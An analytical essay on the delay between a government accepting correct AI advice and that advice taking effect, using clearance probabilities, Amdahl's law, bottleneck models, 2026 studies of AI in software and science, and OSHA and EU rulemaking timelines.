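# Carrying out good advice in time: the gap between knowing and doing when AI speeds up change

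## Why correct advice may not be enough

The execution gap is the delay between a correct recommendation that the people in charge accept and its effect in the world, together with the losses that build up during that delay. Governments have always had this gap. It has become a question for AI policy because developers expect to build systems that give better advice than any human expert, and because the same systems may speed up technological change while parliaments, treasuries and building sites keep working at roughly their old pace. This section assumes that the advice is right and that the decision-maker wants to follow it. Wrong advice and unwilling ministers are serious but separate problems, and setting them aside makes it easier to see how much can still go wrong.

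In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls a presentation at which an engineer from a leading AI firm suggested that advanced AI would soon be able to provide drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay for a new one. Unionised workers at the water authority do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want crews tearing up the streets for new pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. Many poor countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and carry weapons to protect the trade.

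Fukuyama's example is an illustration, with no named city and no durations, and it mixes two kinds of obstacle. A finance minister who thinks schools matter more has not accepted the recommendation, so that objection drops out if we assume a willing decision-maker. A minister who agrees but cannot raise the tax is still stuck. Fukuyama also concludes more than his example supports. He says a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them, yet he identifies the missing piece as an implementation plan for the particular city, which an adviser can write. The example supports the more modest claim that any plan, however good, still has to get past the residents, the union, the treasury and the men with guns, which takes time.

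### The argument for waiting

Some people who expect very capable AI see little reason to worry about any of this in advance. Their argument relies on two concepts: superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and aligned AI, which reliably tries to do what its developers and users legitimately intend.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes and then disputes an argument that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for now. The argument goes that many of the problems caused by advanced AI will arise only after superintelligence exists. If that superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.

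They accept much of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until the AI arrives and produces far more than the chemist did. They say much the same about nanotechnology and technologies for shaping human preferences, which they expect to come late. They think preparing for those now has limited value, though they would still like a few people to learn about them.

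MacAskill and Moorhouse depart from the argument on time lags. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed that up dramatically. If humans stay in control, the officials who make the large decisions will rely partly on what they already know and believe, and they may not learn fast enough to keep up with events. Political terms normally last years, as do the tenures of company chiefs, and finding a replacement can take months or years more. So the leaders in place when superintelligence arrives may well have been chosen by voters and boards before anyone could ask it for advice. Time lags are the reason for early action that bears on execution, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also give others, including that some problems will come before the AI that could handle them and that rivals will strike some bargains only while neither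 knows who is going to win.

A chemist should wait for better AI if a more capable system can produce the same list of promising molecules later in a fraction of the time. A treaty negotiator should start now, because governments' consent takes years to negotiate and faster AI would not obviously secure it. Nor would it obviously replace the years of training a minister needs to understand the subject. One field can include both kinds of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse count human drug trials among the things that are hard to speed up, so a health ministry could sensibly leave the search for molecules to later AI and start now on trial sites and the rules for running them.

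However, they assert these lags more than they measure them. Someone who favours waiting can accept that treaties have taken years but doubt that they have to. The disagreement then comes down to how long each step has taken, and how much of that time was spent on thinking, drafting and searching, which AI could do faster.

### What holds back a very capable system

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He lists five factors that can limit how much or how soon it helps.

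- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to make, communicating with people takes time, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might not help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
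- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little.
- Constraints from humans, including legal requirements, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, both of which worked technically.
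- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

The outside world and human constraints usually limit a public programme most. Crews can dig only so many streets at once, and the council meets on its own schedule. Amodei writes that many things cannot be done without breaking laws, harming people or messing up society, and that an aligned AI would not want to do them. This matters a good deal for the argument for waiting, because an aligned system's good behaviour is part of what makes it slow: it has to go through the tariff hearing and the council vote like anybody else.

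Amodei also argues that other factors heavily limit intelligence at first, but that it later "increasingly routes around" them, though physical laws don't change. For example, rules constrain clinical trials today, but over time AI might help to improve the trial system, help to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or advance the science until some human trials become unnecessary. This seems right, but it is less comforting than it sounds, because a limit that AI will remove in eight years still constrains efforts to solve a problem that is due in three.

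He allows for this in his own forecasts. He is less confident about what AI can do for economies than about what it can invent, and he names corruption and weak institutions as problems that any AI-driven development plan must deal with. He is most hopeful about health, where he guesses that perhaps half of the benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. This estimate is optimistic, but five to ten years is still longer than most governments last.

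Amodei described a smaller case in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A single developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, right away. In a large company, the tool has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and someone has to set it up for everyone. The company's leaders must decide that it is worth, say, 50 million dollars, then explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will get it. Amodei says that big enterprises are adopting the tool much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months later than start-ups. This delay occurs even though the buyer is willing, the product works and no legislature is involved. Amodei has a commercial interest in describing the spread of his product as fast, which makes the delay he concedes easier to believe.

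All of this treats AI mainly as an adviser or a tool, but an AI able to give the advice might also be able to carry it out. The "powerful AI" of Amodei's essay can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including working on tasks for weeks, directing people, ordering materials and controlling robots. It runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a system could draft the mayor's ordinance, look for terms the union would accept, work out compensation with each shopkeeper, run the billing, schedule the crews and eventually direct the machines that lay the pipe. MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee AI brokers that find deals people now miss, and an industrial base that builds more of itself with little human labour. Patel argued to Amodei that AI ought to be easier to bring in than a new employee, which firms do all the time, because it can read a company's messages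 and files in minutes and an employer can copy one vetted model at will. Slow adoption may then only mean that the models are not yet good enough. Even Fukuyama expects, in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, that people will delegate too much authority to machines, which seems to conflict with his claim that a machine could not get past the city's obstacles. If this view is correct, the record of human administrations is a poor guide to how long carrying out advice will take.

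### From recommendation to effect

Economists divide the delay in public policy into two parts. The inside lag is the time needed to recognise a problem and decide on action. The outside lag, which planners call lead time, runs from that decision until the action takes effect. Good AI advice works most directly on the inside lag, since it can help governments spot problems earlier and compare remedies faster, but it does not eliminate that lag. If a mayor accepts a recommendation in January and the council does not vote on it until November, those ten months are part of the execution gap, even though nobody has formally decided anything yet.

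The benefits lost in carrying out advice are harder to see from a schedule. The new water network may reach only half the districts, or the subsidy may end up with the people who used to sell the water.

Between acceptance and effect, a public programme typically has to get through the following steps:

1. Someone obtains legal authority, in the form of a statute, a regulation or a permit, or a treaty where the problem crosses borders.
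2. The government finds the money and hires the staff.
3. Officials enforce the rules on those who would rather ignore them. In Fukuyama's city some of those people are armed.
4. Contractors and manufacturers build the physical parts, whether pipes or vaccine doses.
5. The public cooperates. Households pay the tariff, patients turn up for the injection.

The order of these steps can vary. A mayor who loses the shopkeepers' support at the outset may never get to dig, so public cooperation can come first as well as last. Some steps can also run at the same time, so planners look for the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's shortest possible duration. The bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of the whole project. Speeding up the other steps gains little, as formal models show exactly. A clearance point is a point where a particular person or body must agree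 before the plan can continue.

How quickly a government gets through all this depends on its state capacity, which is its ability to carry out its decisions. It can also save time by preparing in advance. Standing authority is legal power that a legislature grants ahead of time and officials can use when a stated condition holds. At-risk spending means paying for a later step before an earlier one has succeeded, which saves time but may waste the money.

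### Why the same lead time becomes more dangerous

Whether a lead time is too long depends on how much warning the problem gives. Let *W* be the warning time, from when people could first recognise the problem to when a remedy would come too late. Let *L* be the lead time, and suppose for simplicity that the decision itself takes no time. The remedy arrives in time if *L* < *W*. Now suppose that technology advances *k* times faster, so the warning time for a threat it causes shrinks to *W/k*, and that AI makes execution *m* times faster. The remedy then arrives in time if *L/m* < *W/k*.

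Suppose a government has 20 years' warning of a problem and needs six years to carry out its response, which leaves 14 years to spare. If technology moves ten times faster, the warning shrinks to two years and the same programme finishes four years late. Even if AI then halved the lead time to three years, which would be a major achievement, the programme would still finish a year late.

The tenfold figure comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress fit into years. On their model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raise that requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. On conservative assumptions,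 they project growth of roughly ten million-fold, counting from the point where AI research effort matches that of humans. Fukuyama does not expect explosive growth. He doubts that more thinking leads so readily to physical products, because product designers learn by building, failing and changing the design. But the argument about lead times holds even if technology speeds up much less than in an explosion. In the invented example, the programme is late once technology moves three and a half times faster while execution stays at the same speed.

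The harm comes from technology accelerating while people do not and many institutions keep rigid schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything accelerated together, the same events would just happen faster. They therefore offer a second way to picture a century in a decade, in which technology advances at its ordinary pace but every human being is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Fukuyama made a similar forecast to the podcaster Joseph Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*. He said that social institutions have always adapted to new technology after a lag, and that he expects a bigger lag this time because the technology will move so much more quickly.

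MacAskill and Moorhouse also compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If governments had opened talks on controlling nuclear weapons the day fission was discovered and agreed within two years, they would have signed in mid-1928, when hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles already existed and the crisis was a few months away. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier. One participant's recollection does not prove much, but it concerns the kind of decision that gets worse when there is less time to make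 it.

Many problems do not speed up with technology. A city's water gets no dirtier when research moves faster, and each year of delay in cleaning it does about as much harm as the last. Delay is more dangerous with problems that technology itself creates, such as a new weapon, because a remedy that misses the deadline may be worth very little.

AI is the obvious candidate for a problem that changes faster than people can carry out good advice. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The whole increase took no more than half of a four-year term of office.

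When a safeguard has a long lead time, people also have to decide on it while the evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A trustworthy superintelligence would ease the dilemma, but only once it exists. If a safeguard takes five years to put in place and is needed by the end of 2031, work has to begin by the end of 2026. Even an excellent recommendation would come too late to meet that deadline if it arrived in 2028.

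## Estimating how long a plan will take and whether it will survive

Deciding when to start work on a safeguard requires an estimate of its lead time. That estimate is of little use if the plan is likely to fail before it is finished, so planners also need to estimate its chance of survival. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of both, but the results can be absurd when the assumptions are wrong. The best-known case in the study of how governments carry out policy is an example.

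### The odds of getting every clearance

In the late 1960s the US Economic Development Administration tried to bring jobs to Oakland, California, where unemployment among minorities was persistent. It offered money for public works and loans to businesses, and expected the employers who benefited to hire unemployed people. The results were disappointing. In *Implementation* (1984), first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky tried to explain why a programme with money and goodwill behind it achieved so little.

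They counted 30 decision points at which the programme had to stop until people agreed on something. More than one participant usually had to agree, so there were 70 clearances in all. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book, recalls that participants also had to keep to their agreements, and that the book called the whole difficulty "the complexity of joint action".

The count starts fairly late in the life of a policy. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, say implementation begins after legislators have passed the law and committed the funds. They quote Pressman and Wildavsky, who similarly distinguish failing to follow through from failing to start. A recommendation that still needs a statute therefore has more steps ahead of it than the Oakland programme did. Van Meter and Van Horn also remark that when a programme fails, many observers blame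 the plan, often unfairly. Observers could easily blame correct advice from an AI in the same way.

Suppose each of the 70 clearances comes through with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of getting all 70 is then *p*⁷⁰. If *p* is 0.99, the result is about 0.49, so a programme that every participant is almost certain to approve still has only about an even chance of being cleared. If *p* is 0.95, the probability falls to about 0.03, and if *p* is 0.90, it is below 0.001. For a 90% chance of getting all 70, each clearance would have to be about 99.85% certain.

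Plenty of federal programmes work, so something in this calculation must be wrong. If it were right, it would be "amazing that federal programs work at all", as the book's subtitle says. Elinor Bowen proposed a correction in 1982. The simple product rule assumes that one refusal ends the programme, but in practice people who are refused often ask again. If a clearance has a 0.95 chance on each of two independent tries, both tries fail only once in 400 cases. The probability of getting all 70 clearances then rises from 0.03 to about 0.84.

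| Chance of each clearance per try | One try | Two independent tries | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | under 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

Besides persistence, Bowen's tactics include packaging clearances so that one negotiation settles several. If officials group the 70 clearances into ten bundles of seven and each bundle has a 0.95 chance, the odds of the whole are about 0.60. A bundle is harder to agree on than a single item, but bundling still improves the odds as long as each bundle has better than about a 0.70 chance, which is the chance of getting seven separate clearances at 0.95 each. Officials can also try to start a bandwagon. If the first ten clearances have a 0.95 chance each, and that early support lifts the other 60 to 0.999, the programme survives with a probability of about 0.56. Finally, officials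 can drop the parts of the policy that attract the most refusals. The programme then survives by delivering less, and that loss is part of the execution gap.

However, asking again takes time. Among 70 clearances, each with a 0.95 chance of approval, three or four will on average need a second try. If the clearances come one after another and each refusal means waiting for next year's budget round, the second tries add more than three years on average. With Bowen's correction, the programme is much more likely to finish, but somewhat more likely to finish late. That is a very good trade when there is no deadline, but if a threat arrives on a fixed date, a programme that succeeds on the second try may finish too late to help.

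### Where independence fails

Clearances depend on one another. If one department controls ten of the 70, and its minister has decided to back the programme, all ten will probably arrive together. In the extreme case, where a single political mood settles every clearance, the chance of getting them all is 0.95, however many there are. So the product rule underestimates the chances of programmes whose participants tend to agree or refuse together. But participants can also turn against a programme together, and an election may undo a dozen agreements in one night.

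Repeated tries also depend on one another, and ignoring this makes the estimate too optimistic. An official who had a reason to refuse in March will often still have it in June. Suppose that half of all first refusals are final, and that the other half come from people who will reconsider with the same 0.95 chance of agreeing. The chance of getting all 70 clearances is then about 0.16, instead of 0.84. Nobody knows what share of refusals is final in a typical programme, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that share.

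Alexander (1989) re-examined the argument in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions and computations, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes get carried out. This seems right. A programme is about eighteen times as likely to survive if each clearance has a 0.99 chance rather than a 0.95 chance, and nobody can tell the two apart in advance, so the forecast isn't very useful.

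The arithmetic still helps in deciding where to put effort. Suppose 69 clearances each have a 0.999 chance of being granted, and one has a 0.5 chance because the water workers' union may refuse. The programme then has about a 0.47 chance of getting all 70. Making the other 69 certain would raise that to 0.50, while raising the union's chance of agreeing to 0.90 would raise it to 0.84. An AI adviser that identified the doubtful participant early, and worked out what terms might satisfy it, would do far more good than one that improved the other 69 submissions. A government can do better still by removing clearance requirements before the advice arrives.

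### The critical path

Even if everyone agrees to a plan, its steps take time. In an invented ten-year programme to replace a city's water network, engineers and lawyers spend three years on design and drafting. The council then takes two years to approve the plan and the new tariff, officials take one year to award the contracts, and crews dig for four years. Each of these four steps has to wait for the one before, so together they form the critical path. Hiring and training the crews takes two years but can happen while the council deliberates, so speeding it up would not finish the programme sooner.

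Now suppose that AI does all the design and drafting in an instant. It has eliminated 30% of the programme, and seven years remain. Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *f* at 0.3 and *s* at 10, *S* is about 1.37 and the programme takes 7.3 years. As *s* grows without limit, *S* approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which is about 1.43, and the programme takes seven years. Replacing an AI that drafts ten times faster than people with one that drafts instantly would therefore save less than four months. Having the AI award the contracts too would save a year.

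The share *f* has to be a share of calendar time, though managers may be tempted to use staff hours. Design and drafting might take up most of the staff's hours but only three years of a ten-year programme, so an AI that saves 60% of a ministry's staff hours does not shorten its programmes by 60%.

Seven years is also the best case, because the critical path can move. Suppose the crews need land for a pumping station, and buying it takes five years from the start, including appeals. In the original plan this caused no delay, because digging could not begin until the end of year six anyway. If the design is finished at once, the council and contract steps are done by the end of year three, but the crews must wait two more years for the land. The programme then takes nine years, so AI saves one year instead of three. Planners can sometimes recover time by overlapping steps that normally run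 in sequence, as manufacturers did with Covid vaccines.

The remaining time still has to fit within the warning time. If AI removes a share *f* of the lead time *L*, and technology moves *k* times faster, a programme with warning time *W* finishes in time when

*L*(1 − *f*) < *W*/*k*.

A programme with the same structure might have to deal with a threat from new technology, with 20 years' warning. At the ordinary pace of change, it would finish ten years early without AI and 13 years early with it. If technology moved ten times faster, the warning would shrink to two years. Even with AI, the programme would take seven years and finish five years late, or seven years late if there were problems with the land.

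To meet a two-year deadline, AI would have to cut 80% of the original ten years. Eliminating the design stage, the council's deliberations and the contracting would cut only 60%, and the crews would have to do four years of digging in two. Without help, the programme can cope with technology moving twice as fast. If AI does the drafting, it can cope with technology moving almost three times as fast, which is still far short of the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely.

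### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Amdahl's law leaves out money. If AI does the drafting for almost nothing, the drafters' salaries can be spent on other work, which might then go faster too. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) accounts for this in a model of how fast a laboratory, a firm or a whole field makes research progress on a given budget. His results apply to public policy only by analogy, and the analogy holds better for some steps than for others.

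The model has three main ingredients. The share of research tasks that machines can do is γ (gamma), where machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Their average productivity at those tasks is *M*. The strength of the bottlenecks is θ (theta), a number below zero, and the further below zero it is, the more the weakest tasks hold back the rest. If *r*(*j*) is the output at task *j*, the rate of progress is proportional to

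[∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ).

The expression is a kind of average over all the tasks. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one improves without limit, their ordinary average (θ = 1) also grows without limit, but their harmonic mean (θ = −1) never exceeds 2. Whenever θ is zero or less, an output of zero at any task makes overall progress zero. In the model, a refused clearance would be a task with zero output.

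In earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them, with a value of about −1 for the median field. Those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not carry over exactly to differences between machines. Jones, an economist, also notes that inverting one large matrix for a regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster.

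If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

(1 − *q*)^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

Here *q* is the share of research spending that goes on machines and other non-labour inputs before the improvement. It is not the same as γ, because machines that are good value can do half of the tasks while taking only a third of the money. When θ is −1, the ceiling is 1/(1 − *q*)². American and OECD statistics put labour at about two-thirds of research spending, so *q* is about a third, and even infinitely capable machines would multiply the rate of progress by only about 2.25. The ceiling may be lower still, since a lot of non-labour spending pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the ceiling drops to 1.44.

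Jones treats Amdahl's law as the case where θ is −1, but when a third of the work becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 1.5, not 2.25. The difference comes from the third of the budget that used to pay for that work and is now free. If the laboratory spends that money on people, it can put 1.5 times as much labour into the tasks that only they can do, and 1.5 times 1.5 is 2.25.

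Public policy differs most from a laboratory in that some of its steps can't be sped up by reallocating resources. A mayor who saves money on drafting can hire more crews and perhaps lend the planning office some staff, but money can't divide a tariff vote between two councils or shorten a 60-day notice period. For such steps, Amdahl's lower figure is the better guide.

The results change a great deal once machines take over tasks that people do now. Let ρ (rho) be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. With infinitely productive machines, the ceiling becomes (ρ(1 − *q*))^(−1/*b*). If machines take over a quarter of the human tasks, progress can speed up at most fourfold. If they take over 90%, the ceiling is 225-fold. A tenfold acceleration is impossible until machines have taken over about half of the human tasks, however productive the machines are. Once they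 have taken over 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines to reach it.

Jones therefore expects superintelligence to do far more for pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, than for drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work. He also warns that even if research speeds up enormously in some fields, the slow fields will hold back the economy, because it needs the output of all of them.

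These numbers are somewhat encouraging for anyone who expects AI to carry out policy and not just advise on it, because the ceilings are low only while people keep most of the tasks. For a public programme, which steps AI can take over completely therefore matters much more than how well it does the steps it already handles.

### What the 2026 data show

Programmers took up AI earlier and more thoroughly than almost anyone else, so software is a good place to look for bottlenecks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They combined public records of the developers' activity with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The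 table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three, at each stage from writing code to publishing a finished version.

| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes put forward for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

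Coding activity, which they measure by commits, rose 180%, while releases rose 30%. They say this is because people still have to review, combine and launch what the AI writes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which gives a θ of about −3, a tighter bottleneck than Jones's median of −1. At that elasticity, if a stage relies equally on incoming code and human effort, unlimited code raises its output by only about 26% as long as human effort stays the same.

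Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy. So Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. They ran the same analysis on two coding products without AI and found very small effects, which suggests that the comparison mostly works.

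The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for commits. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, so they dropped out of the release estimate. Of some 57,000 adopters of GitHub's own autonomous agent, only about 7,300 remained. The study also covers public projects and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Counting releases also misses any increase in how much each one contains. The developers adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and agents have improved considerably since. If agents now do more of the reviewing, the drop-off between writing and releasing software may be smaller.

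Demirer and colleagues also studied the use of apps after release in four large software marketplaces. The number of new apps rose across the four combined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps were not very good, or people need time to find and try new things, and the data don't show which. If people need time, better programming won't remove that delay, and a new public service could face it too.

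Science has more physical steps than software. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The surveyed researchers said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that would mean doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

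In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) writes that nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the computational work, physical experiments and validation become the bottleneck. Codreanu was more cautious in an interview with Gamble, saying that discovery is still constrained by tasks AI may not yet be very good at.

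The survey fits the bottleneck explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the software study. It relies on what scientists say about their own time, has no comparison group, and was run by a team that includes many Google employees. Most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog, and even where the backlog is growing, testing may not have slowed down. A laboratory might be testing more hypotheses than ever but thinking of new ones even faster.

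They did report spending substantial time checking what AI produced, and usage records from another company are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests. People spend some of the time AI saves in producing an answer on deciding whether to believe it. Even if a recommendation to a government were correct, officials would still have to satisfy themselves that it was.

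Scenarios from Anthropic show how much depends on the remaining human steps. The company's report *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary of the report, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes up nearly 29% of scientists' research time but accounts for less than 12% of the sessions, and scientists hardly use Claude for the tasks that AI is worst at, which include most of the physical ones. In the scenarios, AI with today's abilities roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every non-physical step, output would rise as much as 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic, which sells Claude, calculated these increases from assumptions, and both fields involve very little physical work.

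None of these studies involved people running a government. A developer can publish a new version of a program without a public hearing, and a scientist with too many hypotheses can pick the most promising and set the rest aside. An agency that drafts rules ten times faster must still consult the public on each rule it wants to adopt, and larger measures must be passed by a legislature that sits for a limited number of days a year.

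## Getting legal authority: laws, rules and treaties

Officials who accept good advice may still lack the legal power to act on it. Sometimes an existing law gives them that power, and a president or prime minister can order agencies to use it. Otherwise an agency has to write a regulation within the limits of an existing statute, or a legislature has to pass a new one. If one country cannot solve the problem alone, governments also need a treaty.

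### How long each route takes

Existing powers are usually the quickest route. American employers must keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure people. This general duty let the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cite Walmart in 2009, without a rule about crowds, after about 2,000 holiday shoppers surged into a store and trampled a worker to death. But the duty covers only hazards that an industry already recognises, and new technology produces hazards that are just emerging. OSHA finds the duty hard to use against such hazards, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

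An executive order can take effect the day a president signs it, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Other executive documents are no more durable. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 federal memorandum that required US agencies to notify people about their use of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

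Regulations last longer and take much more time to issue. GAO examined the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. On average, 93 months passed between the first public notice that OSHA was working on a subject and the final rule. The quickest standard took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. The average leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished, such as the one on silica dust, which it had been working on since 1997 and did not issue until 2016.

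OSHA is slower than most agencies at issuing rules. According to GAO auditors cited by The Washington Times (2012), it takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department. At those rates, an environmental rule would take roughly five years and a transport rule four years or less.

The European Union publishes good figures on how long its laws take to pass. The European Commission proposes a law, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree to it. The 415 laws that completed this process in the 2019–2024 term took 20 months on average from proposal to signature, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives averages of 17 months for laws that the two bodies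 settled at first reading and 39 months for those that went to a second. The overall average includes 61 urgent files, mostly on Brexit, Covid and Ukraine. These averaged 1.7 months, and without them the overall average rises to 24 months.

| Route | Time | What the clock covers |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent EU laws | 1.7 months | Proposal to signature |
| Other EU laws | 24 months | Proposal to signature |
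| US workplace-safety standards | 39 months | Proposal to final rule |
| The same standards, with preparation | 93 months | First public notice to final rule |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 68 months | First formal talks to signature |

In the table, a regulation takes longer than a statute, but the European figure leaves out the time the Commission spends gathering evidence and writing its text. The figure also ends at signature, though a law may not apply until years later, and the EU has since lengthened that gap for parts of its AI Act. The treaty in the last row is a single case because nobody publishes an official average for treaties.

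A programme may need several of these instruments in turn. If a legislature spends two years on a statute that only tells an agency to write a rule, and the rule takes five years, nobody has to obey anything for seven years. A government can also accept advice, publish it and assign it to someone without making it legally binding. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest tracing each commitment to the later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause that will make it binding. When they did this for North Carolina's policies on the state's own use of AI, they found that the July 2026 roadmap gives every recommendation an owner and a date. However, the framework that tells agencies to notify people affected by AI also states that it creates no enforceable right.

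### What fills the time

OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue a standard, and 54 of those passed before it published a proposal. Besides drafting the text, much of the work in those months is gathering evidence. Courts require OSHA to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry it affects. Staff and contractors therefore visit worksites, but generally only where the employer lets them in. If they need an industry-wide survey, designing it and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. A formal panel of small businesses, which the law requires for some standards, adds about eight months. The typical team has five people. Heads of OSHA serve for about three years, so the average standard takes longer than two of their terms, and new appointees tend to change the agency's priorities.

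In 1977 OSHA began work on a rule requiring employers to fit devices, little more than padlocks, that stop anyone switching on heavy machinery while a worker is cleaning or repairing it. OSHA published a proposal in 1988 and the final rule in 1989, and it later credited the rule with a 55% fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997. Workers went without that protection for more than twelve years while OSHA prepared the rule.

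Consultation takes up much of the 39 months after a proposal. Employers, unions and others send written comments. OSHA then holds a hearing before an administrative law judge, who can let the parties cross-examine each other's witnesses. OSHA must also consider any further evidence they submit after the hearing. Its staff then revise the text and send it to the budget office again.

Opponents can then go to court, and the prospect of a lawsuit slows OSHA down long before anyone files one. The quickest of the 58 standards, which took 15 months, set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels. Labor Department officials told GAO that the ruling discouraged them from combining standards again. AI might help a lot here, since it could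 write 400 separate assessments at little extra cost. But GAO also found that scientific data on some hazards barely exist, and an assessment can't make up for missing data.

A correct rule can also fail in court if the evidence for it is too uncertain. In 1983 OSHA issued an emergency limit on asbestos, which took effect at once and could last six months. OSHA estimated that six months under the limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projections too uncertain and invalidated it. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them, at least in part. An AI's recommendation could be correct and still fail in the same way, because a judge looks at the evidence in the record and can't check whether the adviser is always right.

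Better office technology has not obviously sped up rulemaking. OSHA took an average of 70 months to issue a standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, while word processors, databases and the web spread through government. But Congress and presidents also added procedural requirements after 1980, so the delays might have been worse without the new tools.

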